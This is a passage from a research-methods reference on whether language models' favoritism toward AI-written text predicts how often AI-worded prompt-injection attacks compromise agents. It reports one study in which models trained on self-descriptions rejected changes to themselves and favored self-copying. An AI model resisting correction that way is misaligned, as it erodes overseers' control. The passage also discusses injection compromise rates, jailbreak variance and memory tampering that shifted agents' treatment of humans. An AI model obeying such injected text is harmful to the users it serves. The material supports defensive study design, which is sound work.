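A measure of bias could well have low reliability even if the bias shows up in every experiment. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave people well-known psychological tests twice, three weeks apart, and the average reliability of the measures was only about 0.45. One of the tests was the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the color of a word's ink when the word names a different color. Nearly everyone shows this effect, which makes it easy to replicate. But if people all show it to a similar degree, small measurement errors are enough to change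 their ranking.

Favoritism could have the same problem. The shared preference that Żatuchin found for GPT-4's product descriptions is a large average effect, but it doesn't guarantee a dependable ranking of models by favoritism. *AMEL* (2026) studied a different bias, the effect of earlier messages on a model's later judgments, and found that differences between 12 models accounted for 2.6% of the variance.

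Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power* that a test is less reliable among university students than among everyone of the same age, because students are more alike. Measurements would probably be less reliable for the same reason in a study limited to the best current models. Including weaker and older models would help, but it would also make it harder to rule out differences in capability as an explanation for any correlation.

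Researchers can estimate the reliability of a favoritism score by splitting the test texts into two random halves, scoring every model on each half and correlating the scores. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) requires a trait to be consistent across tasks and to distinguish models from one another. A favoritism score should meet both requirements before researchers use it to predict compromise rates.

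#### Why the gap is noisier than the rates

Subtracting one compromise rate from another removes much of the real difference between models and keeps the noise. Suppose the true rates for each wording have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and the two rates correlate at 0.95, because a model that is weak against one wording is usually weak against the other. Each rate has a variance of 100, but the variance of the true gap is only

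100 + 100 − 2 × 0.95 × 100 = 10

With 200 independent attempts per wording and rates near 15%, sampling error adds about 6.4 to the variance of each rate and about 12.8 to the variance of the gap. The reliability is then 100 ÷ 106.4 = 0.94 for a single rate and 10 ÷ 22.8 = 0.44 for the gap. Using the same attacks in both wordings would remove some of this noise.

Running 1,000 attempts per wording would also help, raising the reliability of the gap to 0.80. But even unlimited attempts could only raise it to 1, and detecting a perfectly measured correlation of 0.5 would still take 29 models. In Żatuchin's simulations of own-model preference, adding models similarly helped more than adding trials.

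Counting every attempt as a separate observation hides this limit. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), standard errors that ignore how observations are grouped can be too small by a factor of three or more. When Żatuchin treated each product, paper or film choice as a separate observation, the own-model premium looked highly significant (z = 3.9), but the p-value was 0.14 when each pairing of a writer and a chooser counted as one observation.

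#### Models from one family are not independent

Two models from the same developer often share training data and methods, and are sometimes built from the same earlier model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared models' biases across many pairs of opinions and found that related models, such as two sizes of Gemma 3, tended to have more similar biases than models from different companies. Related models also seem to have similar resistance to attack. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, resistance depended more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability.

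If one company's models all have strong favoritism and a wide authorship gap, they mostly repeat a single observation about that company. Suppose a study has 30 models, five from each of six families, and models in the same family correlate at 0.7 in both favoritism and authorship gap. The design effect is then roughly 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.96, so the 30 models provide about as much information as 10 unrelated ones.

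Biologists and linguists have the same difficulty, since related species and related languages share features by descent. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes Joseph Felsenstein's 1985 solution of comparing the differences between related species instead of the species themselves. Researchers could similarly test whether the more biased of two related AI models also has the wider gap. Several such pairs from unrelated companies would be better evidence than the same number of models from one company. But information about which models were derived from which is partly secret, and some developers train their models on the output of other developers' models.

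### What else to measure

Five other traits could create a correlation between favoritism and the authorship gap, or hide one: capability, instruction-following, agreeableness, refusal rate and position bias.

A model's capability can affect both measurements. A weak model might misread a person's hurried note but understand the tidy AI version, which would look like bias without any favoritism. It might also fail to carry out an attack it had fallen for, which would lower its compromise rate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) warns that some low attack rates come from models that fail before producing a usable answer. In that study, small models still followed injected instructions most often, in 4.2% of runs, compared with 1.2% for large open models. In *INFUSE*, scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test correlated only weakly with compromise (−0.28). Researchers should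 record each agent's score on such a test and how often it completes its task when nobody attacks it.

Instruction-following, the tendency to carry out any clear command, is a different trait from agreeableness, the tendency to give way when people push back. Researchers can measure instruction-following with harmless instructions that are easy to check, and agreeableness by having a user object to a correct answer.

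Refusal needs its own test because a model can resist one kind of request but give in to another. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.36) between sycophancy and failures of refusal in Gemini models, but some models that refused harmful requests still gave in to requests for flattery. The attacks themselves may be a poor measure of refusal. In *INFUSE*, no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of attacked runs, so researchers would need a separate set of clearly harmful requests.

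Position bias, which can make a favoritism score look neutral, also varies widely. In the runs Żatuchin examined, models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time.

Adding these traits to the regression as ordinary terms would adjust for differences between models in the overall compromise rate but not in the authorship gap. Each trait must also be multiplied by A, as the bias score is. With only 30 models, adding five interactions would make the estimate of β₃ imprecise, so researchers should choose one or two essential interactions beforehand and report the others as further checks.

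Researchers should also include a *comparison bias*, with no obvious reason to predict the authorship gap. For example, models could choose between two human-written product descriptions that differ only in British or American spelling, and the attacks could use just one of those spellings. If the spelling preference predicted the gap as well as favoritism toward AI did, both scores would probably reflect a general sensitivity to surface features. The comparison is fair only if the two scores are about equally reliable. Researchers should test whether the two correlations differ from each other, because one can be significant and the other not even when they differ only slightly.

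All of these tests need separate sessions, because asking for a credibility rating first makes models act more safely, and *AMEL* found that earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's later judgments. The sessions should still use the same model version and, where possible, the same standing instructions. Different models should write the preference texts and the attacks, because otherwise a defender's preference for one model's writing habits could be mistaken for favoritism toward AI in general.

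### What each result would justify

A positive β₃ across unrelated models, with the main confounders included, would justify using a preference test as a modest warning sign. If the true correlation were 0.5 and both measures followed a bell curve, the more biased of two randomly chosen models would have the wider gap about 67% of the time, or about 60% if the correlation were 0.3. Neither correlation would be strong enough to justify skipping the attack tests.

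A correlation across models could still have a common cause, such as safety training. A positive correlation across topics within each model would be more persuasive, because the model's training is the same for every topic. But differences between topics could also explain that correlation. If AI prose is clearer than human prose mainly on technical subjects, a model might both prefer AI prose and obey it more on those subjects because it is clearer.

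How much a null result means depends on the width of its confidence interval. With 85 independent models and an observed correlation of 0.05, the 95% interval would run from −0.17 to 0.26. If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation above about 0.4 would be unlikely, but one of 0.3 would still be plausible. With eight models, the interval would run from −0.68 to 0.73, which excludes almost nothing. Even a precise null result could not rule out harm from a bias that all models share about equally.

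A negative correlation across models would mean that models with more favoritism had smaller gaps. A floor effect is the first explanation to check. If the newest models have both the strongest favoritism and compromise rates near zero, their gaps must be small regardless of bias. It could also be that models that are good at recognizing AI style prefer it in product descriptions but treat it as a sign of fraud in email. A negative correlation would be a reason not to use the preference test to choose a model. It would not justify making a model more biased to protect it, especially if the within-model correlation were positive.

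With so many scores, traits and scales to choose from, researchers could find some correlation in almost any data. Before collecting the main results, they should register:

- the models, their exact versions and which ones count as a family
- one main favoritism score, stating whether it concerns wording or labels
- the attacks, the harmful actions and the rule for excluding models at the floor
- the full regression, with β₃ as the main result, its expected sign and its scale
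- the confounders and the comparison bias
- the minimum acceptable reliability
- the smallest correlation that would matter in practice
- the number of runs and the spending limit.

Abdullah X fixed the prompts, the models, the analysis and the margin within which an effect would count as negligible before the main run. The plan also included repeat runs and an English version if spending stayed below $6.75. Spending reached $7.10, so neither took place. Researchers who want to know whether their correlation replicates should budget for the repeat runs first.

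## What can be learned by changing the defender's safety training or its bias?

A correlation across models can have a common cause, such as weak safety training. Researchers can better isolate the cause by changing the defender and keeping the attacks the same. It is easiest to compare saved versions of one model from different stages of its training, but many traits change between those versions. Researchers could also raise or lower the model's favoritism toward AI directly and check whether the authorship gap changes too, though this is harder.

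### Following one model through its training

A language model begins as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it in three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it learns to produce the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for good results, such as correct solutions. Researchers call any saved version of the model a *checkpoint*.

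Most companies publish only the final checkpoint or none at all, but a few open projects publish one for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes what is probably the fullest release, which includes the training data for each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists most of the others that researchers could download in autumn 2026.

| Model line | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|
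| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters) | Base, fine-tuned, preference-trained, final |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Olmo 3.1 (32 billion) | The same four, with separate lines for conversation and reasoning |
| Apertus 1.5 (8 billion) | Base, fine-tuned, two intermediate stages, final |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion, built on Llama 3.1) | Fine-tuned, preference-trained, final |
| Zephyr (7 billion, built on Mistral) | Base, fine-tuned, preference-trained |

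Researchers would measure favoritism at each checkpoint and test it with the same attacks in human and AI wording. They should repeat this across several model lines. *Coopshift* (2026), which studied cooperation between models, compared three checkpoints from each of seven lines. If the authorship gap changed in the same direction in all seven lines, chance would be unlikely to explain it (p ≈ 0.016), but six out of seven would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13).

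Base models can complete only part of the test. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even after five worked examples. Researchers can still estimate such a model's preference from the probabilities it gives to two possible answers. But a model that can't answer in the right format can't manage an inbox, so researchers can measure compromise rates only after supervised fine-tuning.

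That is a problem because much of the safety training has already happened by then. OLMo 2's recipe mixes safety examples with ordinary conversations during supervised fine-tuning and adds none in the reinforcement-learning stages. The published checkpoints therefore do not range from little safety training to a lot.

The training stage at which favoritism would appear is also hard to guess, because other biases have appeared at different stages. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints for social stereotypes. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the stereotypes formed in the first 7% of the general stage and changed little afterward. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the measured share of bias in Olmo 3 7B kept growing, from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.5% at the end.

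*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the name of a training stage doesn't explain much about why a bias develops. In the test, a user's message says that a coin toss will decide whether the model gets a harmless or a harmful task. The message breaks off before the result, and a biased model predicts the side that leads to the harmless task. This bias appeared during preference training in the conversational line of Olmo 3.1 32B, but never in the reasoning line of Olmo 3 32B, which went through the same stages. The first line was trained on comparisons of chat answers and the second on comparisons of reasoning, so the data probably mattered more than the method.

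Of the studies that compare models at different stages of training, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is the closest to this topic. It tested whether six models could tell if a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The final version did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and where intermediate checkpoints existed, most of the decline came during supervised fine-tuning. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still separate the two kinds of text well.

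A model can carry information about AI style that its answers don't reflect. If a checkpoint can't identify whether a human or an AI wrote an email, that is therefore weak evidence that AI wording doesn't affect the checkpoint.

### Why the comparison needs a matched control

The authorship gap may narrow between two checkpoints because the later version favors AI less, refuses more requests of every kind, or is more capable. Training changes all three together, so a narrower gap alone doesn't show that favoritism has decreased.

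Each training stage also builds on the one before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that studying a single sequence of stages can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits. It therefore compares five routes, including preference training before reinforcement learning and the reverse.

Chance also affects how easily a safety-trained model can be jailbroken. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of each of 75 small base models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. The order accounted for 19% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked. Researchers who train one copy per condition could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the condition.

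Chang and colleagues also found that two copies from the same general training run broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the copies came from separate runs on the same data. Every version of the defender in an experiment should therefore start from the same base model. Otherwise, if an attack happens to work better on models from one run, the result could be mistaken for an effect of favoritism.

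Even unrelated training can change a model's safety. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on unpopular artistic tastes. Training it to recognize its own writing lowered its average misalignment score from 0.49 to nearly normal. Training it on general-knowledge questions instead worked about as well. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited self-recognition for the whole recovery.

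The open data would let researchers make a better comparison. They could fine-tune one set of copies on a full published mixture and a second set on the same mixture with every safety example replaced by an unrelated one of similar length. This is this reference's own proposal, though Chang and colleagues made a similar swap, replacing one collection of safety examples with another. If the gap were four points in the first set and seven in the second, safety training would have narrowed it by three points.

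This still wouldn't show that favoritism was responsible, because safety training also affects refusals. More safety training doesn't always make an agent safer either, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found with their specially trained Llama model.

### The same gap on different scales

Whether training narrowed a gap can depend on the arithmetic. Suppose human-worded attacks compromise an early checkpoint 40% of the time and AI-worded attacks 50%. After safety training, the rates are 2% and 3% (all invented figures). The gap was ten percentage points and is now one. In log-odds, it has hardly changed:

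ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) − ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = 0.41

ln(0.03 ÷ 0.97) − ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = 0.42

AI wording multiplies the odds of compromise by about 1.5 in both versions. Two other common scales give two more answers.

| Scale | Before safety training | After | Apparent effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 1 | Falls by nine tenths |
| AI rate divided by human rate | 1.25 | 1.5 | Grows |
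| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.42 | No real change |
| Standard deviations on a bell curve | 0.25 | 0.17 | Falls by a third |

The company that runs the agent should measure the effect in percentage points, because they reflect how many extra contracts leak. The right measure is less obvious for someone asking whether the model still responds to AI wording. Log-odds are a sensible default, but using them means assuming that the same wording multiplies the odds of a successful attack by the same factor however resistant the model is, and nobody has tested this for attacks.

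The best way to avoid this problem is to compare checkpoints at similar compromise rates. Researchers could try a wide range of attacks on both checkpoints, then compare the gaps among attacks that succeed about 20% of the time in human wording. The later checkpoint would need stronger attacks to reach that rate, so the two sets of attacks would differ. Researchers should also report the gap for the attacks that both checkpoints faced, and trust the result more if the two comparisons agree.

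Low rates also make the size of a gap hard to measure. About 3,800 independent attempts per wording are enough to detect the difference between 2% and 3%, but even with 4,000, the 95% interval for the log-odds gap would run from 0.13 to 0.70. That interval is wide enough to hide a change of two thirds in the gap, in either direction.

### When training creates a preference for AI text

The clearest evidence that training can create or reverse a preference for AI text comes from search models. A *dense retriever* turns a question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the question's. Earlier studies, which tested only fully trained retrievers, found that they rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026)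 repeated the test at earlier stages of training.

The researchers used two collections of human-written passages, one about scientific claims and one about general questions, and had Llama 2 rewrite each passage. The retriever searched the human and AI versions together, and the researchers recorded how often the right human passage came first and how often its AI version did. The table gives the results of one retriever, Contriever, on the general questions.

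| Training after the unsupervised stage | Human passage first | AI version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| The general questions, with human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| The general questions, with AI versions | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The same model favored human text or AI text depending on its training data. Before training, preferences were mixed across the eight combinations of four retrievers and two collections. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight favored AI text for the top rank, and seven of the eight also did so after training on the AI versions.

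Training on human passages had less consistent effects. It made all four retrievers favor human text on the general questions, but three of the four favored AI text on the scientific claims afterward. However, the scientific collection has only 300 test questions, and the difference for Contriever amounts to about 14 of them.

The MS MARCO result is surprising because people wrote that dataset's passages before modern chatbots existed. Retrievers can evidently develop a preference for AI text without any in their training data. A popular explanation is that retrievers favor predictable passages. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring how predictable each passage was to the trained retriever. The more predictable of two versions got the higher relevance score only about half the time, and 42% of the time for the unsupervised Contriever on scientific claims.

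Retrievers rank passages and don't follow instructions, so these results may not carry over to a defender agent. They still matter for the matched control, because if an AI wrote the safety examples and people wrote the unrelated ones, the two sets of copies could come to favor different writing styles for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The same model, or the same kind of author, should write both sets of examples.

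A retriever biased toward AI-written text could also expose an agent to more attacks, even if the agent itself had no such bias. An agent that searches a document library reads the highest-ranked results, so AI-worded attacks might reach it more often.

### Changing the favoritism alone

Most published attempts to reduce a model's bias toward AI text address only its preference for its own text. The same methods could also reduce favoritism toward AI in general, but they differ in how much else they change in the model.

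The easiest way to reduce the defender's bias is with a better prompt. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models compare answers on one quality at a time instead of judging them overall. This reduced the models' preference for their own answers by 31.5% on average. But a prompt that makes an agent inspect its email more carefully would probably also reduce compromises for reasons unrelated to bias. Asking models to rate a notice before acting had that effect in experiments by Kanaan and colleagues.

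Fine-tuning is another way to change the defender's bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports self-preference scores of 10.5% and 2.1% for the usual chat versions of a Llama and a Qwen model. When both base models were instead trained on the same conversations, the scores were 2.1% and 1.1%. Part of the improvement may have come from the models writing more alike, which would give each less basis for preferring its own text. That part would not help in an attack experiment, where the texts stay fixed.

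Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. This is called *steering*. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, while a panel of three other models judged which summary was better. The researchers found a direction in the activations that separated biased from unbiased choices, and shifted the model's activations along it. They tried two ways of finding the direction, and also tried preference training.

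| Method (authors hidden for steering) | Unjustified choices of its own summary reversed | Justified choices of its own summary reversed | Justified choices of the rival's summary reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, direction from averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimized direction | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The 97% overstates how well steering worked because it doesn't count the correct choices that steering disturbed. Steering by averages mostly made the model choose the rival's summary, whether or not it was better. The optimized direction disturbed about half of the choices that had been correct. Preference training fixed fewer biased choices but did much less damage, so it looks like the better starting point for a test that needs to change favoritism and little else.

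Removing a defender's response to AI writing style may not remove all of its bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but having the judging model paraphrase the rival's answer increased it. The proposed explanation is that once both answers sound alike, the judge favors the one it agrees with. A defender might likewise stop favoring AI prose but still fall for an argument it would have made itself.

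A change in bias may also fail to carry over to other kinds of text. Laubrock added 1,994 judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text to the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 7B. With correct labels, the model learned to separate human and AI news almost perfectly and improved on textbook summaries. It did worse than chance on chat messages, because some features typical of AI news are typical of human chat. A defender that learned to stop favoring AI product descriptions could still favor AI emails, or favor them more than before.

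#### A test in three versions

The following design is this reference's own proposal.

1. Researchers collect about 2,000 pairs of texts, many of them harmless emails. Each pair has a human and an AI version that people rate as equally good.
2. They fine-tune three sets of copies of one defender. The first learns to score the AI version higher. The second learns to give both versions the same score. The third, a control, answers an unrelated question about the same texts, such as which one mentions a date.
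3. Each set contains at least five copies, trained with the examples in different orders.
4. In separate sessions, the researchers measure each copy's favoritism on new emails.
5. They then send every copy the same attacks and legitimate requests in both wordings.

The results might look like this (invented figures, with favoritism in points above the human baseline):

| Version | Favoritism | Human wording | AI wording | Authorship gap in points |
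|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 30 | 15% | 23% | 8 |
| Control | 15 | 15% | 20% | 5 |
| Lowered | 0 | 15% | 17% | 2 |

Dividing the change in the gap by the change in favoritism gives the size of the effect:

(8 − 2) ÷ (30 − 0) = 0.2 points of gap per point of favoritism

The control's favoritism of 15 would then account for three of its five points. The other two remain even when favoritism is zero, so they must come from something else, such as clearer writing.

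Researchers would need about 1,250 independent attempts for each version and wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point difference between the raised and lowered versions. They would need more if the copies within a set differ from one another.

A second round of experiments could use steering instead of fine-tuning. Steering is reversible, and researchers can vary its strength, so they could check whether the gap grows steadily as the steering gets stronger. Lasnier and colleagues have already steered a general form of trust, but nobody seems to have steered favoritism toward AI.

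### What agents believe about who is human

Changing what the agent believes about the other party can also change the bias. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* did this in January 2026 with an exercise that psychologists use to study prejudice between arbitrary groups. Its 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, played pupils at a school. Each agent divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one version of the table, column 7 gave both pupils 12 points, while column 4 gave 15 to the pupil from the agent's own group and 9 to the other. Lower column numbers meant more favoritism.

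When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns close to 7 on average. The next table gives their average choice when the recipients came from different groups. Its three columns differ in how much the other group's pupil lost for each point the agent's own side gained.

| What the agents were told | Loss twice the gain | Loss equal to the gain | Loss half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
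| The other group are agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| The other group are humans | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| Humans, but the agent's profile casts doubt on it | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| Humans, but the agent's memory casts doubt on it | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Humans, with doubt in both places | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |

The agents favored their own group over other agents. This bias disappeared when the experimenters described the other group as human. It returned when someone altered the agents' profile to say that every counterpart was simulated, or added notes to their memory suggesting the same. The profile change alone had a modest effect. For the first kind of table, the choices made after that change differed from the same-group choices by only about one and a half times the published standard errors, although the study reports the difference as highly significant.

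The underlying bias was for the agent's own group, and the second row is evidence against reading it as loyalty to AI. Agents that believed they faced humans treated them as well as their own side. The tampering made them doubt that the others were human, so they went back to treating them like a rival group of agents. Real people could still suffer from that. But the experiment never had an agent choose between an AI and a person when it was sure which was which and shared a group with neither.

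The experiment does show that an agent's treatment of someone can depend on who it believes they are, and that ordinary text in its profile or memory can change this belief. The researchers' defense was a filter that replaced unverifiable claims about identity with a note of uncertainty before the agent stored them. With the filter, the average choices returned to between 6.70 and 6.96.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found something similar for a model's belief about itself. The researchers told models which model they were, sometimes giving a rival's name instead, and concluded that a model favors a name partly because it identifies with that name.

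The school exercise did not test security, because no agent received a harmful request, had access to confidential information or could refuse. An attacker who can rewrite an agent's profile has already compromised it, and could probably do more harm than skewing how points are divided. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and playing a pupil is very different from managing an inbox.

A direct test would keep the email identical and vary only the agent's belief about who sent it. One group of agents would have a verified record that the sender is a person, a second would have a verified record that the sender is an AI agent with the same job, and a third would have no record. The researchers would check the belief in separate copies of the agents, for example with the study's own question about how likely a real human is to be taking part. A higher compromise rate among agents that believed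 the sender was an AI than in both other groups would be much better evidence of favoritism than any division of points.

### Does the change act only through favoritism?

All of these tests depend on the assumption that the intervention affects the authorship gap only by changing favoritism. Economists call this the *exclusion restriction*. If fine-tuning also made the defender more suspicious of polished prose in general, that suspicion would shrink the gap, and experimenters would wrongly attribute the effect to a change in favoritism.

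There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models only on descriptions of what they are, with no goals or preferences. Some of the models then rejected changes to themselves and approved of copying themselves more often. Nguyen found that training Llama 3.1 8B on bad advice about sports or finance reversed its bias toward harmless tasks in the coin-toss test, although the training data contained nothing like that test.

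Reducing a model's bias can also reduce its general ability. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) tried to reduce social bias in Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by 23.4%, and steering lowered it by 3.9%. A drop as large as the 23.4% could lower the compromise rate by itself.

The control groups are not necessarily neutral either. Tagade and colleagues used random labels when training some models to identify their own writing, and this made later misalignment worse. In Laubrock's experiment, the copies trained with random labels varied a lot from one run to the next. Using two controls, such as training on an unrelated question and no extra training, would show whether the choice of control matters.

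Researchers can't prove the exclusion restriction, but they can look for signs that it fails:

- **Human-worded attacks.** Their success rate should stay about the same in all versions, as in the invented table. If it falls from 15% to 5% in the lowered version, the training has made the agent more resistant in general.
- **Legitimate requests.** If favoritism is the cause, lowering it should also shrink the advantage that AI wording gives harmless requests. If only the attacks lose their advantage, the agent has more likely learned to spot fraud.
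- **An unrelated gap.** A comparison bias, such as the gap between attacks in British and American spelling, should not move.
- **A second method.** Fine-tuning and steering have different side effects. If both lower favoritism by 15 points, both should narrow the gap by about the same amount.
- **Random pushes.** Steering in random directions of equal strength should leave the gap alone. Laubrock used 50 such directions as a comparison.
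- **Place.** Steering should matter when it applies while the agent reads the attacker's email and decides what to do, and not when it applies only to the user's instructions.

This kind of test could also miss a real effect. With 1,250 attempts per version and wording, the 95% interval for the difference between two gaps is about plus or minus four points. If the gap stayed at five points while favoritism fell from 30 to 0, that would be good evidence against an effect as large as the one in the invented table, but it would not rule out an effect of two or three points. The result would also apply only to the retrained model.
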